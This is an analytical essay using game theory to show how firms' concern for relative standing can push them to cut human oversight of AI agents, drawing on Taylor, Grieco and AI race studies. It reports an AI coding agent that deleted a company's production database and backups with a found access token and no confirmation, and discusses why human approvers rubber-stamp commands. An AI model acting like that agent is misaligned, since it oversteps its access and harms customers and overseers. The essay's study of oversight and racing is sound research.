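# Relative standing and the point at which competitors cut human oversight of AI

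## Human oversight and competition for relative standing

Human oversight of AI means people reviewing, approving or correcting what an AI system does before or while it acts. Oversight takes time and money, so a firm that keeps it can fall behind a rival that does not. In models of such competition, each competitor usually has its own payoff, and some models add a desire to outdo the rival. That desire can lead competitors to drop oversight even when this leaves all of them worse off.

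Suppose two firms, A and B, sell booking software to hotels. Both run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as rewriting code or moving customer records. Each firm has to decide whether its staff must approve the agents' actions. Cutting oversight means letting the agents act with less human review to save money or time.

### What approval costs and what it prevents

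When an engineer must approve every command, she stops her own work to read it and the agent sits idle until she answers. Both delays cost the firm money. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers who approve each action of the company's coding agent face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. It also reports that business customers who let an automated check approve actions ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic sells the product, and the developers who switched may have been busier to begin with, so the gap may overstate the effect of dropping human approval.

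Human approval can prevent accidents like the one at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, reports that an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the cloud provider. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent used an access token it had found elsewhere in the system and did not ask for confirmation first. A person who saw the command beforehand might have stopped it. Rental businesses lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to pick up a car.

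Human oversight of AI might be weak because people who approve commands all day approve nearly everything. Claude Code's users accept 97% of its permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine ones, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a mock environment and had nothing of their own at stake. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar habit among experienced developers, who take an agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

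Human review works better when people review fewer things and each one matters more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of its single commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) mathematically models a manager who hands work back and forth between people and an AI. In the model, all-human operation gives the highest quality and the least volatility at the highest cost, and all-AI operation gives the reverse. Suppose that A and B both have this useful kind of oversight.

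Outsiders can seldom see how a firm balances human oversight against competition. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, Amazon responded to a run of outages in March 2026 by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by their juniors. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

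### Three games that two firms can find themselves in

A firm's absolute payoff is what it gains or loses, without comparison to other firms. This example sets it at 0 for both A and B when both keep oversight. Four things change when a firm cuts oversight. The sizes below, in units of $100,000 a year, are illustrative and not based on data.

- The real gain (a), here 1, is the cost saved or output added by cutting, which nobody else loses.
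- The transfer (t), here 5, is what the firm takes from its rival, in this case hotels that move to the cheaper and faster supplier.
- The private loss (p), here 2, is the expected accident cost (the size of the damage times its probability) that falls only on the firm that cut.
- The shared harm (h), here 2, is the expected accident cost that one firm's cut imposes on each firm alike, for instance because hotels grow wary of all such software.

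If only A cuts, A gets 1 + 5 − 2 − 2 = 2, while B loses the transfer and bears the shared harm, for −5 − 2 = −7. If both cut, the transfers of 5 cancel and each bears the shared harm twice, for 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −5. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps oversight | B cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 0, 0 | −7, 2 |
| A cuts oversight | 2, −7 | −5, −5 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B keeps oversight, A's best response is to cut it (2 against 0). If B cuts, A's best response is still to cut (−5 against −7). Cutting is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever B does, and by symmetry it is also B's. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing its choice alone. The only equilibrium here is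 for both to cut. Each then gets −5, although each would get 0 if both kept oversight, a pattern known as the prisoner's dilemma.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that treats AI safety risks as problems in game theory, includes a similar scenario. The strategy chief of one of two leading AI platforms must choose between phasing in automation, with protections for human workers, and automating fully at once. Both platforms do well if both hold back, but a platform does worst if it alone holds back and gains the most if it alone automates fully. Full automation is therefore the better choice whatever the other platform does. However, the scenario is mainly about jobs, and approval of the AI's actions is only in the background.

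Different payoffs can produce a different game. Suppose hotels are slower to change supplier, so the transfer is 2, and the shared harm occurs only once, because the first firm's accidents have already damaged the industry's reputation and the second firm's do no further damage. A firm that cuts oversight alone now gets −1 and its rival gets −4. If both cut, each gets −3.

| | B keeps oversight | B cuts oversight |
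|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A cuts oversight | −1, −4 | −3, −3 |

This is a coordination game in which each firm's best response is to match the other's choice to keep or cut its reviewers. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both keep and one where both cut, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A can convince B that it will keep its reviewers, B's best response is to keep its own.

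Such assurances have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows this with a model of firms that replace workers with AI and thereby reduce demand for what all of them sell. When adjustment is frictionless and the number of firms passes a critical level, full automation is strictly dominant for every firm. If the cost saved on a task is smaller than the demand lost, all the firms would have earned more had none automated. Even if they agree that restraint would raise profits, each firm still does best by automating fully. These firms seek only profit, so a race of this kind can start without any concern for relative standing.

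The game becomes chicken when harms compound. Suppose the transfer is 5 again, and accidents at both firms would bring in a regulator, raising the shared harm each firm bears when both cut oversight from 4 to 7.

| | B keeps oversight | B cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 0, 0 | −7, 2 |
| A cuts oversight | 2, −7 | −8, −8 |

Now a firm does best to keep oversight if its rival cuts it (−7 against −8), and to cut oversight if its rival keeps it. In each of the two equilibria where neither firm randomizes, one firm cuts oversight and the other keeps it, and each would prefer to be the one that cuts. The danger is that both cut, each expecting the other to keep oversight.

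In the prisoner's dilemma above, A gains 2 by cutting oversight whether B keeps or cuts it, because each firm's cut adds the same amounts to the payoffs whatever the other does. When effects add up like this, one choice is always dominant, barring an exact tie. The other two games, coordination and chicken, therefore arise only when the effect of one firm's cut depends on what the other firm does.

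### Why gains in standing cancel

A competitor's relative payoff is its absolute payoff minus its rival's. If A's absolute payoff is x and B's is y, A's relative payoff is x − y and B's is y − x. These always sum to zero, so both firms cannot be ahead at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that cuts its reviewers while its rival keeps them has a relative payoff of 9, and its rival has −9. If both cut or both keep their reviewers, each has a relative payoff of 0.

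The transfers cancel in the same way, since A and B take equal amounts from each other. Each firm's absolute payoff is then the real gain less the accident costs, a − p − 2h. How readily hotels switch does not affect where the firms end up once both have cut oversight.

A wasteful race is an outcome in which all competitors cut oversight and each ends with a lower absolute payoff than if none had. For A and B, this happens when the real gain is smaller than the private loss plus the two shared harms, or a < p + 2h. Here the gain is 1 and the losses total 6. If the gain were 7, both firms would cut oversight and each would come out ahead by 1. Cutting much routine approval may likewise leave all competitors better off, if the results of Anthropic's study carry over to ordinary work. The definition counts only the competitors, so a race that benefits all of them isn't wasteful even if it harms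 people outside it, such as customers. The car rental businesses that lost their bookings were customers of PocketOS.

The wish to be ahead can cause a wasteful race even when absolute payoffs alone would not. The earlier additive game is an example if the transfer is 2 and all other figures are unchanged.

| Outcome | A's absolute payoff | B's absolute payoff | A's relative payoff | B's relative payoff |
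|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A cuts | −1 | −4 | 3 | −3 |
| Only B cuts | −4 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Both cut | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that cares only about its absolute payoff keeps its reviewers whatever the rival does, since 0 beats −1 and −4 beats −5. But a firm that cares only about its relative payoff cuts them whatever the rival does, since 3 beats 0 and 0 beats −3. If both firms care only about relative payoff, they finish level, each 5 worse off than when they started. The shared harm doesn't affect their choice because it leaves the gap between them unchanged, so they would cut just as readily if the harm to each were ten times as large.

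### Losing oversight that nobody wished to lose

Competition for relative standing concerns people who worry about a gradual loss of human control because it could cause that loss without anyone wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover or any scheming by AI. It holds that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people's work, taxes and consent, and that competition erodes this dependence. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that cede control to AI, states adopt AI to keep their power relative to other states, and those who resist eventually lose their place to those who do not. Rules that require oversight would help for a time,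 but the more value they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind.

The argument is verbal and specifies no payoffs, so it leaves open whether the firms face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, or whether some of them simply gain from having fewer reviewers. It also conflates two motives, since the firms mostly want to survive and the states explicitly seek relative power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), one of whose two targets is the account of Kulveit and colleagues, questions gradual scenarios on other grounds and identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Another possible reply is that AI advisers loyal to their owners could foresee the trap and help them negotiate a way out. This has some force in a coordination game, where the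 parties need only trust one another. But in a prisoner's dilemma where no binding agreement is possible, an adviser loyal only to its own firm would recommend cutting oversight.

Most real competitors presumably care about both their own payoff and the gap. In the last table, a firm that puts no weight on standing keeps its reviewers and one that cares only about standing dismisses them, so a firm must switch at some weight in between. A short formula in the four quantities gives this tipping point. The answer may be different when there are more than two competitors, when they meet year after year, or when whoever causes an accident has to pay for it.

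## How a weight on relative standing enters a utility function

One number is enough to describe how a firm mixes concern for its own payoff with concern for the gap to its rival. Call the firm i and its rival j, and write πᵢ and πⱼ for their absolute payoffs. The firm's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − w·πⱼ

The relative weight w, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the rival's payoff that the firm subtracts from its own. The same utility can also be written as

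Uᵢ = (1 − w)·πᵢ + w·(πᵢ − πⱼ)

The second line, which multiplies out to the first, is an average of the firm's absolute payoff, with weight 1 − w, and its relative payoff, with weight w. At w = 0 only the firm's own payoff counts, and at w = 1 only the gap measured by its relative payoff counts.

The weight is also the most a firm would give up to make its rival a dollar poorer, so a firm with w = 0.5 would give up as much as 50 cents. In the last game between the two hotel software firms, where the transfer is 2, if only A cuts oversight, A gets −1 and B gets −4. With w = 0.5, A's utility is then −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, which is more than the 0 it gets if both firms keep their reviewers. With w = 0.1, A's utility from cutting oversight is −0.6, so it keeps its reviewers.

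A firm acts on its utility, but a wasteful race is defined by absolute payoffs. The two measures usually rank the firms' final outcomes the same way. If both firms finish with the same payoff π, each has a utility of (1 − w)·π, so for any w below 1 each firm prefers the shared outcome with the higher absolute payoff. Two firms that have both cut oversight and each have a payoff of −5 would both prefer that neither had cut it, even if each cares strongly about being ahead.

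### Taylor's games of difference

The political scientist Michael Taylor described this mixture in a 1976 book. In the revised version, *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), each player's utility is a weighted sum of its own payoff and the other player's. Taylor calls a negative weight on the other's payoff "negative altruism". In a special case that he calls the game of difference, a player maximizes λ·pᵢ + (1 − λ)·(pᵢ − pⱼ), where p is payoff and λ lies between 0 and 1. This is the utility above with w = 1 − λ. Taylor calls the gap pᵢ − pⱼ a player's superiority or, after Hobbes, its eminence, and he fears that the pursuit of it matters especially between states.

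If the players start in a prisoner's dilemma, the game of difference is also a prisoner's dilemma for every λ above 0, and a more severe one. Taylor measures severity by the temptation, which is what a player gains by defecting while the other cooperates. To restate his formula for the hotel firms, let T be the payoff of a firm that alone cuts oversight, S the payoff of a firm that alone keeps it, R what each gets if both keep, and P what each gets if both cut. The temptation is T − R for a firm that cares only about its own payoff. With a relative weight it is

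(T − R) + w·(R − S)

The added term is w times the rival's loss when the cut lowers its payoff from R to S. In the first prisoner's dilemma between A and B, cutting oversight raises A's payoff by 2 and lowers B's by 7, so A's temptation to cut is 2 + 7w.

A weight on relative standing can also change the type of game. Taylor shows that chicken becomes a prisoner's dilemma if both players put enough weight on superiority. His payoff matrix implies that this happens when w exceeds (S − P)/(T − P). (The digitized text of the book has a different numerator, which does not follow from the matrix.) In the hotel firms' game of chicken, T is 2, S is −7 and P is −8, so the threshold is 0.1. If B has already cut, A loses 1 by cutting too, but B loses 10, so cutting is worthwhile for A at any weight above 0.1.

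At λ = 0 only the difference counts, and defection is then dominant in every prisoner's dilemma and every game of chicken, because in both a lone defector ends up ahead of the other player. Taylor states that defection is dominant whatever the original game, but this is not true in general. Suppose that in the game with a transfer of 2, a firm that cuts oversight bears a private loss of 8 instead of 2. If A alone cuts, it gets −7 and B gets −4, so a firm that cares only about the gap would keep its reviewers.

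Some motives fall outside the range of w. A player with goodwill towards the other has a negative w, and Taylor shows that enough goodwill can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperation is dominant. A player who wants equality dislikes a gap in either direction, which no value of w can express. Taylor also considers players who care about each other's utility and not just each other's payoff, so that A is unhappy because B is happy, B is happier because A is unhappy, and so on. If each subtracts the same share w of the other's utility, with w below 1, player i's utility comes to (πᵢ − w·πⱼ)/(1 − w²). The divisor is a positive constant, so the players choose as they would if each subtracted w times the other's payoff instead.

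### Grieco's fear of falling behind

International relations scholars took up the idea in a debate about why states cooperate so little. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argues that a state with no higher authority to protect it must worry about how much its partners gain, and that theories of cooperation through international institutions overlook this. The formula usually attributed to him is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is greater than 0. It appears in *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Knowt. The notes to Grieco's essay call k a "sensitivity coefficient" to gaps in gains, which fits the formula.

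Collecting terms gives U = (1 + k)·V − k·W. Dividing by the positive number 1 + k gives V − [k/(1 + k)]·W and does not change which choice is best. Grieco's k therefore corresponds to w = k/(1 + k).

| w | Taylor's λ | Grieco's k | Most the competitor would pay to cost its rival $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 25 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 cents |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80 cents |
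| 1 | 0 | no finite value | $1 |

A coefficient of k = 4 and a weight of w = 0.8 represent the same preference, so numbers from different papers need to be converted before they are compared. No finite k gives w = 1, so a state with Grieco's utility always puts some value on its own payoff.

A state that cares about the gap may turn down a deal that benefits it. Grieco quotes the political theorist Kenneth Waltz, who imagines two states dividing a gain in the ratio of two to one. If one state gets 1 and its partner gets 2, the first state's utility is 1 − 2w with the deal and 0 without it. It refuses if w is above 0.5, which is equivalent to k above 1. An agreement between two AI developers to keep human oversight could fail for the same reason if it benefited one of them much more than the other.

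Grieco insists that the motive is defensive. He writes that some states may want to be ahead, but all fear that others will get ahead, and he calls them "defensive positionalists" to distinguish them from Taylor's negative altruists. The formula does not capture this distinction. If V is larger than W, the term −k(W − V) is positive, so a state that is ahead enjoys its lead as much as a state equally far behind resents its lag. A purely defensive competitor's utility would fall by k times the gap when it is behind and gain nothing from the gap when it is ahead. The table applies both versions to firm A in the game with a transfer of 2, with k = 1.

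| Outcome | A's absolute payoff | B's absolute payoff | A's utility if the whole gap counts | A's utility if only being behind counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A cuts | −1 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Only B cuts | −4 | −1 | −7 | −7 |
| Both cut | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

If the whole gap counts, A cuts oversight whatever B does. The utilities are the same as the payoffs in the first prisoner's dilemma, where hotels switched supplier more readily and neither firm cared about standing. If only being behind counts, A keeps its reviewers if B keeps its own (0 against −1) and dismisses them if B dismisses its own (−5 against −7). This is a coordination game, where assurances can work. The single weight w cannot represent a competitor that only fears falling behind, so it overstates how readily that competitor would cut oversight first.

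Grieco compares k with a coefficient in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races that rises with one state's fear of another. Richardson's coefficient describes how strongly a state arms in response to its rival's weapons. It is closer to a rule of behavior than to a preference, and it does not convert into w.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but matters much less if the absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma or if there are more than two competitors. Snidal cites Taylor's book, and if his weights on absolute and relative gains add up to 1, as Taylor's do, the weight on relative gains is w. The hotel firms are an exception to his point about the starting game, because with a transfer of 2 their absolute payoffs do not form a prisoner's dilemma,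 yet w = 0.5 produces one. In a later exchange, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions allow him to avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes the concern for relative gains to the situation that states are in, whereas earlier work attributed it to their preferences.

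### What the comparison requires

Subtracting a share of B's payoff from A's makes sense only if both are in the same unit. If each player cared only about its own payoff, A could count in dollars and B in euros without changing the game. Taylor points out that once a player puts weight on the other's payoff, it must be able to convert between the two payoff scales and must know the other's payoffs, which he considers a strong assumption for some applications. A firm, for example, seldom knows its rival's accident costs.

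Measuring the two payoffs in different units has the same effect as changing the weight. Suppose A counts its own payoff in units of $100,000 but enters B's loss of 4 units as 400, in thousands of dollars. With w = 0.5, cutting oversight alone appears to be worth −1 + 0.5 × 400 = 199 to A, when the correct figure is −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. Two booking companies can both count in dollars, but two governments have more difficulty finding a common unit because part of what they gain or lose is security or prestige, which have no market price.

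With this utility, the starting point of each scale doesn't affect what a firm chooses. If A already earns 10 before either firm decides, its utility is higher by 10 whether or not it keeps its reviewers. If B already earns 10, A's utility is lower by 10w either way. The earlier tables could therefore set the payoffs to 0 when both firms keep oversight without changing anyone's choice. Taylor asks players to align the starting points of their scales as well as the units, but here only the units need to be aligned. A defensive competitor does need aligned starting points, because it has to know who is behind.

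If standing is measured as A's payoff divided by B's, it depends on the firms' starting payoffs. If both firms start at 10 and A alone cuts oversight, A ends up with 9 and B with 6, a ratio of 1.5. If both start at 100, they end up with 99 and 96, a ratio of 1.03. If both start at 0, they end up with −1 and −4, a ratio of 0.25, which makes A look far behind although it is ahead. The difference between their payoffs is 3 in all three cases.

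### When the weight has no effect

A relative weight changes a competitor's choice only through what that choice does to the rival's payoff. The proof takes two lines. Hold the rival's choice fixed, and write Δ for the change that the competitor's own decision to cut oversight brings about:

ΔUᵢ = Δπᵢ − w·Δπⱼ

If Δπⱼ = 0, then ΔUᵢ = Δπᵢ, and w has dropped out.

Suppose A lets its agents process its own staff's expense claims without anyone's approval. Hotels don't notice, and any mistake harms only A. A will do this if the saving exceeds the expected loss from mistakes, however much it cares about beating B. The weight on relative standing matters if the agents handle hotel bookings, because removing approval there takes customers from B or damages B's reputation along with A's. But if A's experiment without reviewers mainly taught B how to cut its own costs, B's payoff would rise, and a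 wish to be ahead would make A less willing to try it.

The result holds for the defensive competitor and for any other player that always prefers more for itself when the rival's payoff is fixed, whatever the exact form of its utility. A player that wants equality can be an exception, since it may turn down a gain that would put it too far ahead.

The lemma bears on an account of the AI arms race in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that AI is making work cheap to automate faster than people can check it, and one section applies this to two competing economies. Each economy's security utility is its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient" greater than 0. Alignment, the degree to which AI systems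 do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. They state that *because* ψ is positive, an economy that pauses to improve safety loses relative security if its opponent continues to race. They conclude that all players drive alignment down to the minimum.

This utility has the same form as the one above, with capability in place of payoff and ψ in place of w. By the lemma, ψ can affect the decision to pause only if one economy's pause changes the other's capability, and the section includes no such effect. Suppose each economy would reach a capability of 100 by racing, and pausing would lower its own capability by 10. If the opponent races, the utility of the economy that pauses falls from 100 − 100ψ to 90 − 100ψ, a loss of 10 for every ψ. The opponent's progress reduces security, and more so when ψ is larger, but the reduction is the same whether or not the first economy pauses.

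Economies race in this model because their utility depends only on capability. Catalini and colleagues write that the contest values relative capability over absolute safety, but their formula gives safety no value, so even an economy indifferent to its opponent would race. The formula also yields the prisoner's dilemma they describe only if ψ is above 1. Each economy has a utility of 100(1 − ψ) if both race and 90(1 − ψ) if both pause, so both are better off racing when ψ is below 1 and pausing when it is above 1. A ψ above 1 means that each economy would give up more than one point of its own capability to take one point from the other.

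The paper makes the same argument about rival AI laboratories, again on the ground that ψ is positive. It only sketches these parts and leaves the full formal treatment for a later version, but a simple example can fill the gap. Misaligned AI can harm economies other than the one that deploys it. Suppose that racing still adds 10 points to an economy's capability but imposes an expected harm of 12 points on each of the two economies. An economy that races then changes its own payoff by −2 and its opponent's by −12, so its utility changes by −2 + 12ψ. At ψ = 0, each economy pauses. At ψ = 0.5, each races whatever the other does, and both end up with payoffs 14 points lower than if both had paused.

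## The weight at which cutting oversight becomes the dominant choice

In the two-economy example, racing lowers an economy's own payoff by 2 points and its opponent's by 12. An economy that gives its opponent's loss a weight of w values that loss at 12w, so it races once w exceeds 2/12, or about 0.17. The tipping point is the competitor's own loss divided by the loss it inflicts. The same formula applies to A and B once their losses are written in terms of the real gain, the transfer, the private loss and the shared harm.

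### The base game

The game below and its tipping point are new and based on Taylor's utility function. No published paper appears to derive such a threshold for human oversight.

Let xᵢ be 1 if firm i cuts oversight and 0 if it keeps it, and let v be what each firm earns when both keep it. With the real gain a, the transfer t, the private loss p and the shared harm h defined as before, firm i's absolute payoff is

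πᵢ = v + (a + t − p − h)·xᵢ − (t + h)·xⱼ

The example uses v = 10, a = 1, t = 2, p = 2 and h = 2, in units of $100,000 a year. Apart from v, these values are the same as in the earlier game with a transfer of 2, so every payoff is 10 higher. If A alone cuts, it gets 10 + 1 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 9, and B gets 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. If both cut, each gets 10 − 1 − 4 = 5.

| | B keeps oversight | B cuts oversight |
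|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 10, 10 | 6, 9 |
| A cuts oversight | 9, 6 | 5, 5 |

A's cut changes its own payoff by a + t − p − h and B's by −(t + h). With the utility Uᵢ = πᵢ − w·πⱼ, the cut changes A's utility by

ΔUᵢ = (a + t − p − h) + w·(t + h)

Cutting is the dominant choice when this is above zero, which happens when w exceeds

w* = (p + h − a − t) / (t + h)

In the example, w* = (2 + 2 − 1 − 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.25. By cutting oversight, A gives up $1 to make B $4 poorer, a price of 25 cents for each dollar B loses. The weight w is the most that A would pay per dollar, so A cuts oversight when w is higher than w*.

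Neither v nor the rival's choice xⱼ appears in ΔUᵢ, so A's best choice is the same whatever B does. At w = 0.1, the payoffs above turn into these utilities:

| w = 0.1 | B keeps oversight | B cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 9, 9 | 5.1, 8.4 |
| A cuts oversight | 8.4, 5.1 | 4.5, 4.5 |

A does better by keeping its reviewers in both columns (9 against 8.4, and 5.1 against 4.5), and so does B by symmetry. At w = 0.5 the order reverses:

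| w = 0.5 | B keeps oversight | B cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 5, 5 | 1.5, 6 |
| A cuts oversight | 6, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Now A does better by cutting, whether B keeps oversight (6 against 5) or cuts it (2.5 against 1.5). Both firms cut, and each gets a utility of 2.5 when it could have had 5. In money, each earns $500,000 instead of $1 million. The hotels, the agents and the accidents are the same in both tables.

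The two firms can have different weights. If A has w = 0.5 and B has w = 0.1, A cuts and B keeps, so A earns 9 and B earns 6. This is not a wasteful race as defined earlier, because only one firm has cut, but both firms earn less than they would have if A had cared less about standing. B bears most of the loss, and retaliating by cutting its own reviewers would lower its earnings from 6 to 5.

### When the weight decides the outcome

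The weight on standing determines a firm's choice only if w* lies between 0 and 1. The table shows cases below, within and above that range, with t = 2, h = 2 and v = 10 held fixed and the other two figures varied.

| Condition | Example | w* | Payoff to each if both cut | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a above p + 2h | a = 7, p = 2 | −1.25 | 11 | Both cut at any weight from 0 to 1, and both gain |
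| a between p + h − t and p + 2h | a = 3, p = 2 | −0.25 | 7 | Both cut at any weight from 0 to 1, and both lose |
| a between p − 2t and p + h − t | a = 1, p = 2 | 0.25 | 5 | A firm cuts only if its weight is above w* |
| a at or below p − 2t | a = 1, p = 8 | 1.75 | −1 | Both keep oversight at any weight from 0 to 1 |

Whenever a + t exceeds p + h, a firm that cares only about its own payoff does better by cutting oversight, so w* is negative. A firm would then keep its reviewers only if it had enough goodwill towards its rival. With a = 3, for example, it would have to be willing to give up more than 25 cents to make the rival a dollar richer.

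In the bottom row, p − a is at least 2t. A firm that cuts alone gains a and t and loses p and h, while its rival loses t and h, so the gap between them moves in the firm's favor by a + 2t − p. In this row the private loss is large enough to make that amount zero or less, so cutting alone does not put the firm ahead, and a firm that cares only about being ahead has no reason to do it. This row is the earlier counterexample to Taylor's general claim about games of difference.

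If two firms dismiss their reviewers only because each wants to beat the other, the race leaves them worse off, at least in a game whose effects are additive. When w* is above zero, p + h exceeds a + t, so a is smaller than p + h − t. It is therefore also smaller than p + 2h, which is the condition for a wasteful race. Not every wasteful race depends on a concern for standing, because firms may also race for profit alone, as in the second row.

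The third row also limits Snidal's claim that relative gains matter much less outside a prisoner's dilemma. There, they have no effect on the choice while w is below w*, but above w* they make cutting oversight dominant.

Published AI race models include cases like the rows in which standing plays no part. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with people in a repeated race between two companies, each of which chooses Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Each company gets 1.0 for the round if both choose Safe and 2.0 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe company gets 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. These payoffs fit the base game exactly, since choosing Unsafe raises a company's own payoff by 1.4 and lowers the other's by 0.4, whatever the other does. The tipping point is −1.4/0.4 = −3.5. On the round payoffs alone, both companies should choose Unsafe and both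 gain, as in the top row.

That race lasts at least five rounds and then stops with a probability of 0.2 after each round, so it runs for nine rounds on average. When it ends, a company may lose everything it has earned, including any prize for winning, and this is more likely the more often it has chosen Unsafe. The loss is private because it falls on that company alone. If both companies choose Unsafe throughout and the maximum risk is 60%, their round payoffs double, but each has only a 40% chance of keeping them, so each expects 0.8 of what it would have earned by staying Safe. The prize makes the comparison worse because it is also at risk. Changing the private loss alone can therefore turn a race that benefits both companies into a wasteful one.

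People do not seem to respond to that loss as the algebra predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran the race with 338 participants and set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants often chose Unsafe even at 90%, and the frequency did not differ significantly between 60% and 90%. Their measured risk preferences did not predict their choices. The most robust predictor was the opponent's previous move, with participants more likely to choose Unsafe after the opponent had done so. Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

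In the base game, neither the rival's last move nor a firm's position affects its best choice. One explanation for why participants behaved differently is that they were defensive competitors in Grieco's sense, who minded being behind and took little pleasure in being ahead. But participants who fell behind were also about to lose a prize, so they may have tried to catch up just for the money. The evidence on position is also weak. The analysis was exploratory, and the estimated effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

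*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) draws similar boundaries for a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns more. Let s be how much faster an unsafe developer moves than a safe one, and pᵣ the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster for the developer.

- If pᵣ is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, and it also spreads.
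- If pᵣ is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), safety is better for the group, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- If pᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3s), safety is better for the group and also spreads.

For an unsafe developer who moves 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are about 33% and 78%. They separate three regions, in the same order as the first three rows of the table. In the first, everyone gains from cutting; in the second, everyone loses but cuts anyway; and in the third, everyone would hold back if only absolute payoffs counted. The test is weaker than dominance because it only compares what two strategies earn against a population split evenly between them. These boundaries leave out any weight on standing. Including it could do new damage only above the upper boundary, where developers who cared only about profit would have stayed safe.

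### Why shared harm counts for less

Collecting the terms of ΔUᵢ differently shows how a concern for standing treats each of the four quantities:

ΔUᵢ = a − p + (1 + w)·t − (1 − w)·h

The real gain and the private loss count once, because they change the firm's payoff and the gap by the same amount. The transfer counts 1 + w times, because it makes the firm richer and the rival poorer. The shared harm counts only 1 − w times, because it doesn't change the gap. A firm with w = 0.5 treats an accident that costs both firms $200,000 the same as one that costs it $100,000 and its rival nothing. At w = 1, shared harm has no effect on the decision.

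Under the formula, a concern for standing makes competitors ignore catastrophe only at w = 1. With a = 1, t = 2 and p = 2, the tipping point is 1 − 3/(2 + h), which rises with the shared harm h.

| Shared harm from one firm's cut (h) | w* | Payoff to each if both cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.75 | −11 |
| 28 | 0.9 | −47 |
| 298 | 0.99 | −587 |

The pattern follows from how much A loses for each dollar that B loses. The shared harm takes as much from A as from B. When h is small, much of B's loss is the transfer, from which A loses nothing. When h is very large, nearly all of B's loss is shared harm, so A loses almost a dollar for each dollar that B loses. Only a competitor whose w is close to 1 would accept that. If p − a is below 2t, w* rises toward 1 as h grows but never reaches it. If p − a is 2t or more, w* is at least 1 whatever the harm,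 and no firm with a weight up to 1 cuts.

So a large shared catastrophe restrains everyone except competitors who care almost exclusively about standing. A firm with w = 0.9 dismisses its reviewers at any shared harm below 28. Just below that level, the cut lowers its own expected payoff by almost 27 units, or $2.7 million a year, to make its rival about $3 million poorer. If both firms cut, each loses about $5.7 million. A firm with w = 0.5 would stop at a shared harm of 4, where each firm would lose $900,000 if both cut. The most harm a competitor will risk therefore rises with its weight on standing, and rises steeply as that weight approaches 1.

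The restraint also depends on what competitors believe, because h is an expected loss. A firm that underestimates the probability of a disaster by a factor of ten will use an h ten times too small. Determining how far such errors move w* requires a closer look at the inputs.

### Does anyone count a rival's share of a disaster as a gain?

The discount on shared harm comes from the term −w·πⱼ. When an accident lowers B's payoff by two units, that term raises A's utility by 2w, as if A took some comfort in B's loss. It is hard to imagine a chief executive counting a rival's losses as a gain after a failure of AI agents had cost the whole industry millions.

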